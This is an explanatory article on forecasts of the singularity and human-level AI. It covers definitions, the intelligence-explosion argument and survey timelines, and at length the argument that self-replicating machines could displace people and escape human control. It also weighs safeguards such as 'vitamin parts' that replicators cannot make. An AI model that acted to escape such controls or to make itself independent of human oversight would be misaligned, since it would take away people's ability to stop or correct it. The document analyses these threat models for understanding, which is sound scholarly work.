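# Predictions of the singularity and human-level machine intelligence: the spread of dates, the self-replication argument, and the forecasting record

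## What is being predicted, and how a forecast is stated

Predictions of the singularity and of human-level machine intelligence concern when, if ever, machines will match people across most mental work, and what will happen after that. Scientists, engineers and forecasters have been naming dates since about 1950, and these range from a few years to several centuries ahead. A separate argument, dating from 1863, is that the decisive moment comes when machines can reproduce without human help, because they would then displace the people who built them.

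Some of the spread in dates is only apparent, because forecasters use the same name for different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differing definitions. They add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

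### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for what happens once technology creates an intelligence greater than human intelligence. Progress would speed up because something smarter than people would be driving it, and it could create something smarter still in even less time. Beyond this point, Vinge wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

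Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Only the first, in which computers "wake up", is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Large networks might also wake up together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. A singularity in Vinge's sense therefore requires superhuman intelligence of some kind, but not strictly a human-level machine. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of technology approaching a "singularity" in human history, but Vinge took him to mean very fast ordinary progress, which Vinge thought would yield only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

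In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning, which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give alongside the loose one in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. If a quantity *x* grows at a rate of *kx*, in proportion to its own size, its growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If the rate is *kx*² instead, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For example, when the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so all the doublings fit within four years. On paper, *x* becomes infinite at the end of those four years, and that point is the singularity. Real systems normally hit limits long before then, which bends the curve into an S. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use the word for any very rapid take-off of AI, whether or not the equations contain an infinity.

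The mechanism behind most versions of the idea is the intelligence explosion. It comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and his argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines. (People managed to design this one, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work.)
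4. The better machines do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The argument is weakest between its last two steps. A machine may be able to improve itself but gain only a little each round, or take longer over each one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) weigh two opposing effects. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, but discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. They write *r* for the returns to research effort. Once machines do all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1.

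Chan and colleagues also specify the size of the explosion, as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Good started from a machine that beats everyone at everything, but their version requires much less, because a machine that was good at AI research and poor at most other things could start the same loop. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin before human-level machine intelligence arrives, so the two need separate forecasts.

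### Human-level machine intelligence, by several definitions

"Human-level machine intelligence" is a broad term for machines that match people across most mental tasks. Anyone predicting when it will arrive has to specify which people, which tasks and at what price.

The large surveys of AI researchers use two definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

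An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should also have full automation of labour (FAOL), or be close to it. Yet respondents predicted that FAOL would arrive decades after HLMI, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The definition of HLMI also varies between surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

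Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined more loosely still. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, traces one definition to 1997, when AGI meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, has the most exact definition. The panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale to customers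 that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A doctor's job shows how much these differ. Suppose a machine with no hands, working through a screen and a microphone, can take a patient's history, read the scans and blood tests, make the diagnosis and choose the treatment, all better than 95% of doctors. It costs twice as much per hour as a doctor, and it is just as good at the desk work of every other profession.

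This machine easily meets Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI. It also meets the panel's, which covers only non-physical tasks and allows a price five times the human one. It is not HLMI, because it cannot feel an abdomen for a swelling or set a broken bone, and because it costs more than the doctor. It also falls short of FAOL, because surgeons would still have jobs that no machine could do. Surgeon was one of four occupations that Grace and colleagues asked about by name. Whether the machine meets OpenAI's definition is arguable, and depends on how much of the world's valuable work is physical and on whether a system that needs a human signature on each prescription counts as "highly autonomous".

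If this machine went on sale in, say, 2031, one person could fairly say that AGI had arrived, while another, using the HLMI definition, would say that HLMI had not.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters who agree on a definition may still be predicting different moments, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three. The first is capability, when some system can do what the definition requires, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability is part of products and working routines that many people use. The third is the onset of social transformation, when the effects appear at scale in productivity, employment or national security.

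These gaps can last decades. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast economic effects, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be correct. It is uncertain how far the factory precedent applies to AI, since software spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The imaginary doctor would spread more slowly because hospitals have to buy it and regulators have to license it, but that delay would not make a forecast of capability wrong.

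Capability is easy to confuse with adoption. Sarma and colleagues summarize the survey's FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording excludes adoption. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents misread the question in the same way.

### How a timeline is stated

A timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive. In its barest form it is a single year, and a single year is ambiguous: "by 2045" might be a best guess, an outer limit or a year by which the speaker feels nearly sure. A median is clearer. It is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. But it fixes only one point, and two people who share it can disagree about almost everything else. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who give these chances that human-level machine intelligence will have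 arrived:

| | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 50% | 95% |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 65% |

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a median date for human-level machine intelligence that is 20 years away. Ana expects a long engineering job of roughly known size, so most of her probability falls near that date. Ben thinks that today's methods are either nearly sufficient or a dead end, and does not know which, so his probability is split between much earlier and much later dates. A government that believed Ben would prepare now, while one that believed Ana could reasonably wait a while. Reporting both forecasts as "20 years" omits this difference in spread, which is what matters most to either government.

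For this reason, surveys usually collect several points from each person. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, each pairing a year with a probability. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. They gave the other half fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every year, and averaged the curves.

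Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For instance, the fitting used a gamma distribution, a family of curves that always rise to 100% eventually. If Ben thinks there is a real chance that the machines never come, no curve in that family can represent his view.

The result also depends on how forecasts are combined. If a third forecaster, Cy, gives a 10% chance within 20 years and 40% within 50, the median of the three medians is still 20 years. But the average of the three probabilities at 20 years is 37%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% later. Reports often call either date "the median".

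Most timelines also carry a condition. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which sets aside war, economic collapse or a worldwide ban. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predict when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. They think it will probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also urge such a slowdown, which would leave their forecast untested rather than prove it wrong.

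A forecast's median date is earlier when it assumes the event will happen, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows. In its spring 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though medians taken over many people do not multiply exactly. Even odds therefore fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the conditional median of 2050 that a headline would likely use.

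### Machines that improve and machines that reproduce

Writers have proposed two triggers, or capabilities whose arrival is supposed to set off the singularity. One is self-improvement, the loop Good described in which machines design better machines. The other is self-replication, in which a machine or program makes a working copy of itself without human help.

Neither intelligence nor self-replication implies the other. A virus is not intelligent, but Chan and colleagues note that viruses replicate and spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and deliver them patient by patient. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but never copied itself. Its engineers could copy it, and Genewein and colleagues count the ability to be duplicated exactly, memories included, among the basic advantages of digital minds. But a self-replicating program has to find a computer, move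 itself there and start running without anyone arranging it.

Self-replication and self-improvement also produce different kinds of growth. If each machine takes a month to build an identical copy of itself, the number of machines doubles every month until materials or energy run short. This growth is exponential, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Self-improvement changes the machine and may also change how long the next round takes, which could make growth hyperbolic.

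In practice, copying and improvement can reinforce each other. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The copies would be used to improve AI, though the company would be the one making them. Copying can also lead to improvement without a designer, as it does in living things, if the copies vary and the better ones leave more copies. Vinge argued that this route is slow because natural selection has to try everything out in the real world, while a mind can run through the possibilities in its head.

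Self-improvement and self-replication face different obstacles. For self-improvement, Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. A machine that builds copies of itself from raw matter has to find ore, energy and spare parts. Engineers call the share of these that it can supply for itself its closure. A program that rewrites its own code needs almost no closure, as long as people keep making the chips and paying for the electricity.

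## 1863 to 2017: the argument that self-reproducing machines would displace their makers

Four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler applied its theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863. Butler, then a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, thought that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as rulers of the Earth. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals, one that evolved because people kept and improved the machines that were useful to them, rather than through natural selection. The watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

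Butler's letter is half satire, and it is inconsistent about whether machines will reproduce themselves. He first writes that the birth of new machines "will remain always in our hands". Machines would then depend on people for the survival of their species, and so have a reason to treat people well, as farmers do their livestock. A few lines later he allows that machines may eventually grow reproductive organs of their own, because people would like nothing better. He expected machines to gain control even without this, because people were already spending more and more of their lives tending them. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and he took any reply that this was impossible as proof that people were already enslaved.

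Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned most machinery for fear of how it might evolve. He argues there that machines can have a reproductive system even though people have to make them, just as red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees to pollinate it.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, referred to Butler's *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture, saying that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Unlike Butler, he did not mention machines reproducing.

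### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s it was still unclear whether a machine could copy itself in principle. One common objection was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line does when it makes cars. Another was that a machine would need a description of itself to work from, and if that description were part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

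John von Neumann met both objections by giving the machine four parts:

1. The constructor reads the description of a machine and builds that machine from spare parts.
2. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
3. The controller switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order.
4. The description is a tape that specifies how to build the constructor, the copier and the controller.

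The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine still lacks a tape, so the controller starts the copier, which duplicates the original tape, and then puts the duplicate into the new machine. Finally, the controller switches the new machine on.

The machine therefore uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to duplicate. The copier can duplicate the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier can copy a page in any language, so the tape does not have to describe itself and the regress ends. If the machine used its tape only as instructions, its offspring would have no tape and could not reproduce.

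Living cells work the same way, as Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) note in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA study. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and separately copies the DNA for its offspring. Von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann described a physical self-reproducing machine only informally. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the part its instruction tape calls for, and throws it back if not. For a rigorous proof, he used an infinite grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Each square changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbors. He showed how to lay out a pattern on this grid that builds a copy of itself.

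The proof shows that a machine can reproduce itself in principle, but the machine in the sea of parts is supplied with complicated, ready-made components. Von Neumann also did little work on whether such machines would improve over generations, although his design allows for inheritance, since a change to the tape alters the offspring and all its descendants. In an engineering document, Freitas and Gilbreath note that a machine will follow instructions to build something unlike itself, or even harmful to it, as a cell does when a virus infects it. They come close to Butler's conclusion when they add that if a general-purpose constructor ever made a copy of itself complete with the program for making more, the process could become "explosive", and such machines "would tend to drive out all other 'species'" that lacked the ability.

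### NASA's lunar factory

The study took place at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. One team looked at whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself from lunar soil. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) begin the study's history with a 1977 request from NASA headquarters for a study group on machine intelligence.

Its design starts from a "seed" of 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The seed takes a year to unpack into a disc 120 meters across, under a roof of solar cells. Robots dig up soil, a chemical plant extracts the useful elements, and other machinery casts, cuts and assembles the parts. The factory then makes 100 tons of its own components each working year, so its replication time is one year. The team chose the mass and replication time as trial values after comparing earlier proposals.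 Freitas and Zachary (1981) call the component figures "only crude estimates".

Growth from this seed depends heavily on how the factories share the work:

| Working years | Output if each factory builds its own copy | Output if all factories build each copy together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,600 tons a year | 8,300 tons a year |
| 10 | 51,200 tons a year | 1.2 million tons a year |
| 18 | 13 million tons a year | 3.7 billion tons a year |

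When all the factories cooperate, each copy is finished and starts contributing sooner, so output grows about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. The study's claim that the factories would roughly match the industrial output of all humanity after 18 years holds only in the cooperative case. With simple doubling, they would produce about 1/280 as much. In the study, each working year also takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night, so the 18 years of growth would take 36 calendar years.

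All these figures assume full closure. Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, an appendix to the study, reports that a member of NASA's advisory council saw no reason for such timidity about the subject. The member said that "a lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated", and suggested programming one to reproduce itself. But a lathe does not make its own motor, wiring or electronics, and its steel has to be supplied.

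Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must make every part, power every process and control all the work. Their figure for matter closure, 90% to 96%, comes from earlier designs for space factories that were not meant to replicate. People on Earth would send up the other 4% to 10% as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

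A self-replicating lunar factory would have to process far more soil to get the last few percent of the elements it needs than to get the rest. Freitas and Zachary calculated how many kilograms of soil it would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. Between 2 and 14 kilograms would supply over 90% of the required elements by mass. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements found in American industry. Rare elements account for the difference. The calculation covers only raw materials, and a factory with all the right elements may still be unable to make a microchip.

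Parts raise a similar problem, because each new machine needs parts that may require further machines. If each part adds, on average, half a new part to the list, the full list is twice as long as the original. If each adds nine-tenths of a part, the list is ten times as long, and if each adds one or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary conclude that full closure is possible in theory but that the size of the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

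NASA never built the factory. Participants in a June 1980 workshop had suggested that a fully autonomous replicating system could be operating in the asteroid belt by 2040.

### From robots to copied minds

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an economic version of the argument in *Robot* (1999). He compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot-run industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and even without hostility toward people would bid up prices until people could no longer afford to live.

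Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted that passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in Wired magazine. He saw self-replication as the danger common to robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines, because a single replicator can become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

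In Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* (2010), Will Wright, the designer of the computer game The Sims, combined self-replication with self-improvement. He argued that a machine able to understand its own construction could design a better version, with new generations following in as little as a few hours. The article summarizes this as self-awareness leading to self-replication, and then to better machines made without people. Replication adds little to the argument, because Wright's generations are redesigns rather than copies. His argument is Good's intelligence explosion described as reproduction. IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) also mixes the two ideas when it describes superintelligent machines that "beget even smarter machine progeny".

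The economist Robin Hanson argues that copying alone could transform the economy. Training a human worker takes about two decades, but if software could do the same job, adding a worker would cost no more than copying a program onto another computer. In Live Science's *Intelligent Robots Will Overtake Humans by 2100, Experts Say* (2013), Hanson estimated that economic output doubled about every 1,000 years after the agricultural revolution and every 15 years after the industrial one. With machines as capable as people, it would double every week or month. Monthly doubling multiplies an economy by about 4,000 in a year. Weekly doubling multiplies it by more than four quadrillion, so materials or energy would run short within a year.

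Hanson's forecast for people is much milder than Moravec's. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he expected that people would have to retire but would collectively get rich very fast because they would own most of the capital. In the same feature, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber expected self-replicating robot factories to spread through the asteroid belt, the solar system and eventually the galaxy. He thought most advanced AIs would head for space because it has far more resources than the Earth's surface.

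### The argument in five premises

These writers differ on details, but the version in which machines displace people needs five premises:

1. Machines copy themselves without human help.
2. The copies inherit variations, so that the types best at reproducing become more common.
3. The machines compete with people for the same resources.
4. Their numbers grow faster than human numbers.
5. Nobody can stop them.

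If all five hold, machines end up with the resources that people need. Much of the argument's force comes from the arithmetic of growth, which is easy to work through. Suppose there are 8 billion people and 8,000 self-copying machines, or one machine for every million people. The machines double every 2 years and the people every 35. After *t* years the machines have multiplied by 2^(*t*/2) and the people by 2^(*t*/35), so their numbers are equal when

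2^(*t*/2) = 1,000,000 × 2^(*t*/35).

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives *t*/2 − *t*/35 = 19.93, and so *t* is about 42.3 years.

| Year | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 billion | 256,000 |
| 20 | 11.9 billion | 8.2 million |
| 30 | 14.5 billion | 262 million |
| 40 | 17.7 billion | 8.4 billion |
| 42.3 | 18.5 billion | 18.5 billion |
| 50 | 21.5 billion | 268 billion |

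In year 30, almost three-quarters of the way to the crossing, people still outnumber the machines 55 to 1. Starting with a thousand times as many machines only halves the wait. Human population growth hardly matters, since with a constant population the crossing comes after 40 years. The result is very sensitive to the machines' doubling time, however. If they doubled every 20 years, the crossing would take about 930 years, and if they doubled more slowly than people, it would never come.

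The sum shows only that numbers would cross. Whether the machines would displace anyone depends on the other premises.

### Can machines do without human industry?

No machine yet proposed comes close to building itself from raw matter. *Could the Singularity Happen Without Human Intervention?* (2014), an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, applies this limit to AI. A program might rewrite its own software, but it cannot mine ore or replace worn-out chips, so its hardware will age and its improvement will stop unless people help it or it controls very capable robots.

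The obvious reply is Butler's example of clover, which relies on bees to reproduce but still spreads as long as the bees keep coming. People will likewise keep supplying chips for as long as they profit from it. Freitas and Zachary also observe that industry as a whole already has closure, because its machines and the people who run them make all the machines there are. On this view, automation only has to replace people, one job after another, until the economy can reproduce without them, and no single robot has to copy itself.

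This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. A world economy with no human workers would require nearly full automation of labor, a far larger achievement than a robot that can build another robot. The machines' dependence on people would also fall over many years, during which people could still cut off supplies. Unlike Butler's bees, which don't know they are pollinating clover, people can notice what they are doing and stop.

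Molecule-sized machines might not need mines and chip factories, since they could be built from a few common elements. This idea underlies fears of "grey goo", in which such machines consume everything around them to make more of themselves. In *Coming soon (or not)*, a 2008 post, the physicist Richard Jones argues that rigid mechanical parts are poorly suited to warm, wet natural environments. Heat keeps molecules in constant motion, and even cooling with liquid nitrogen only halves the size of the vibrations. A device that needed both an extreme vacuum and temperatures near absolute zero would be very expensive to operate and could not spread through natural environments.

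The transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov replied in the discussion that factories could keep such machines cold and still make a profit by producing solar cells and chemical plants. Even if they could, a machine that has to stay in a refrigerated vacuum chamber could not spread uncontrolled outside it. Jones accepts that tiny medical devices will come, but expects them to work on different principles from the mechanical designs. Since bacteria already copy themselves in warm, wet conditions, a modified organism is the more plausible small replicator, and Joy also listed it.

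### Who does the selecting?

In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 feature, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt accepts that machines will evolve but expects them to become friendly, because the environment selecting them "consists of humanity". Rothblatt argues that there is no market for a bad robot, just as there is none for a bad car. Somebody may build a malicious machine at home, but Rothblatt thinks friendly machines will help catch it.

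Butler had also observed that people select machines for usefulness, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He thought this was how people would come to depend on them. Buyers choose what benefits them now, and a long series of sensible purchases can produce an outcome that none of them wanted. For example, drivers chose cars for speed and comfort, while other people breathed the exhaust.

Rothblatt's argument also assumes that machines need buyers. If machines could copy themselves without help, the most common types would be those that left the most copies, and people's preferences would matter only if they affected that number. Her objection is therefore strong only while people control production.

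Another objection is that machines need not vary at all. Mutations in living things come from copying errors, but a digital file can be copied perfectly and checked afterwards, and engineers could design a replicator to shut down if its program changed. These measures would prevent accidental evolution but not deliberate redesign by people or by the machines, and the NASA team wanted later factories to differ from the first. Some versions of the argument also don't depend on variation, since identical copies could still use up everything within reach.

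### Would they need what people need?

Two species can share a territory if they live off different resources. Schmidhuber applies this principle to the machines, which he expects to move into space, where conditions are hostile to people but energy is plentiful. By his figures, the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the machines would have little reason to fight over the planet.

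If the machines keep multiplying, separate niches only postpone their competition with humans. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that a shell of 100-ton factories completely enclosing the Sun near the Earth's orbit would take more than 10^19 units and about as much matter as the Earth contains. A single seed would reach that number in only 63 doublings. Long before the last doubling, the machines would need sunlight that now reaches the Earth and matter that the Earth is made of.

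The economist's answer is that people and the owners of machines can both gain from trade, even if the machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 chairs or bake 100 loaves in an hour, while a person can make 1 chair or bake 10 loaves. The person bakes, the machine makes chairs, and each chair trades for two loaves. The person then gets 5 chairs for an hour's baking, instead of the 1 they could have made. The machine's owner gets two loaves for each chair, while the machine could have baked only one in the same time.

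But people can gain from trade and still earn too little to live on. The example assumes a fixed number of machines, but owners can add more when copies are cheap. If a machine that bakes 100 loaves an hour costs a dollar an hour to run, owners will keep adding machines until 100 loaves sell for about a dollar, ignoring the cost of flour. A person who bakes 10 loaves an hour then earns about ten cents an hour. Moravec's warning applies here, because people with only their labor to sell could be priced out of food and land even if no machine harms them.

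Hanson's answer is that people would live on what they own. A fixed share of the economy doubles in value whenever the economy does. But his forecast describes people collectively, and many people own almost nothing. Someone without capital gains nothing when capital doubles. The forecast also requires machines, or the people who control them, to keep honoring the property claims of owners who no longer work. So displacement depends less on how fast the machines multiply than on who owns them and whether that ownership lasts.

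### Fast growth without displacement

Bacteria are the best test of whether replication alone is enough to displace people, and in billions of years they have not done so. They copy themselves without help, they vary, and they compete with people for food and sometimes for the human body. Under good conditions some species double every 20 minutes, and at that rate the descendants of a single cell would weigh as much as the Earth in less than two days.

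Their growth stops because food runs out, waste builds up, and viruses, predators and immune systems kill them. Machines would have limits too. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that factories on a flat surface eventually block one another, so that only those at the edge can expand, and that about 3 billion seed units would cover the Moon. A doubling time measured early on is therefore a poor guide to where growth will end.

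Defenders of the argument can answer that a limit on growth helps people only if it takes effect early enough. The machines in the growth calculation need only about 21 doublings to match human numbers. They might also get past obstacles that stop bacteria, by moving to a new energy source or by planning ahead. This answer is fair, but it assumes that the machines are intelligent, so the argument then depends mainly on their intelligence rather than on their ability to reproduce.

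*More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-replicating machines, recounts the physicist Frank Tipler's 1980 argument that any advanced species would send out self-reproducing probes, because one probe would open up all the resources of another solar system. Since no probes have turned up here, Tipler concluded that no such species exists. Their absence is equally consistent with self-reproducing machines being harder to build, or easier to stop, than calculations based on repeated doubling imply.

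### Could people stop them?

Vitamin parts, which a self-replicating machine needs but cannot make, would give people some control over its reproduction. A factory that has to import its microchips stops multiplying when the shipments stop, and engineers could deliberately design a factory that cannot make one essential part. According to *The Next Evolution*, another historical chapter, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek was the only early writer on machine evolution to engage seriously with the idea that people might control the reproduction of robots. Butler and the scientist J. D. Bernal thought that people could probably do so only by giving up technology altogether.

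The logician Selmer Bringsjord is more confident. He argues in Scientific American that machines follow their programming, so careful programming will keep them under control, and his main worry is secret work on intelligent weapons. In the same article, however, the engineer Hod Lipson notes that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are meant for robots that people program, and become hard to enforce once robots program each other.

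Making self-reproducing machines depend on a part they cannot make is a more reliable safeguard than good programming, because it works even if the program is faulty. But each such part adds cost and possible delay, so a factory's owners have a reason to remove the dependence, and a rival who does so first will grow faster. Butler saw this when he wrote that human interest lay in giving machines the power to reproduce. Keeping the safeguard would require an agreement that binds competitors, which is difficult but not impossible. The claim that nobody can stop the machines is therefore a prediction about politics, which the machines' ability to reproduce does not prove.

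### Neither necessary nor sufficient for a singularity

Self-replication is not sufficient for a singularity, because something can replicate without being more intelligent than humans, as bacteria do. A factory that covered the Moon with copies of itself might be disastrous or very useful, but technology would advance no faster than before unless some of the copies could do research. The IEET essay makes the related point that grey goo could destroy life on Earth without any superintelligence.

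Self-replication is not necessary either. Good's machine could design its successors and leave people to build them. Hanson's copied workers could transform the economy while companies did all the copying. Even the loss of human control does not require self-replication. In his letter, Butler expected machines to gain supremacy while people were still making them. The microbiologist Joan Slonczewski described a similar future in comments to Live Science, comparing people to mitochondria, which were once independent bacteria and now do little except supply energy to the cells that absorbed them.

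Self-replication could end machines' dependence on people. "Were mankind to cease", Butler wrote, the machines of 1863 "would be as badly off or even worse". That remains true as long as people run the mines, power stations and chip factories. To outlive humanity, a machine civilization would need full closure, at least across its industry as a whole, so self-replication is necessary for that outcome. But it is not sufficient, because machines that could manage without people might still leave them alone, trade with them or remain their property.

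## 1950 to 2005: the first dates, from Turing to Kurzweil

Butler never said when machines would overtake people. Alan Turing gave the first famous date, but for a much smaller event. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

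Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his prediction, but he offered some arithmetic. He leaned toward the lower end of estimates that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, and he thought that 10^9, half the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, would be enough for the imitation game. He didn't see speed as an obstacle, because the parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 billion digits, if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a simple program that could learn like a child and then educating it.

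No machine met the description by 2000. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at once. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy, slangy young person, interrogators identified it correctly in only 27% of games. Without the persona they were right 64% of the time, which still meets Turing's wording, although the undergraduates among them were right 72% of the time, above his limit of 70%. The prediction came true about 25 years late, and it also took far more storage than Turing allowed. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed with the same persona, consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, which fill more than a thousand times his 10^9 digits.

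Turing gave a later date on BBC radio in 1952. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in the game with no questions barred. His 1950 estimate was too early, but this one now looks too late, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask whatever they liked, though only for five minutes.

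### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, and Allen Newell were among the founders of AI research. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk that Simon had given in November 1957 at a banquet for operations researchers. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
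2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

They based this on a handful of programs. One, which they had written themselves, proved theorems, another designed small electric motors, and a third, running on a computer in Illinois, composed counterpoint. They also believed they had begun to understand how people use rules of thumb to solve problems for which no systematic method exists.

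The chess prediction came true in substance in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. The theorem prediction took about as long. Moravec (1998) cites a 1996 program that proved a conjecture in algebra after mathematicians had failed for sixty years, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The music prediction is hard to score because it depends on which critics count.

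The psychology prediction is sometimes quoted incompletely. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) ends it at "qualitative statements", which would make it almost certain to come true, since most theories in psychology are qualitative statements of some kind. The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording. They also report that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to talk of machines that think, learn and create without defining those terms.

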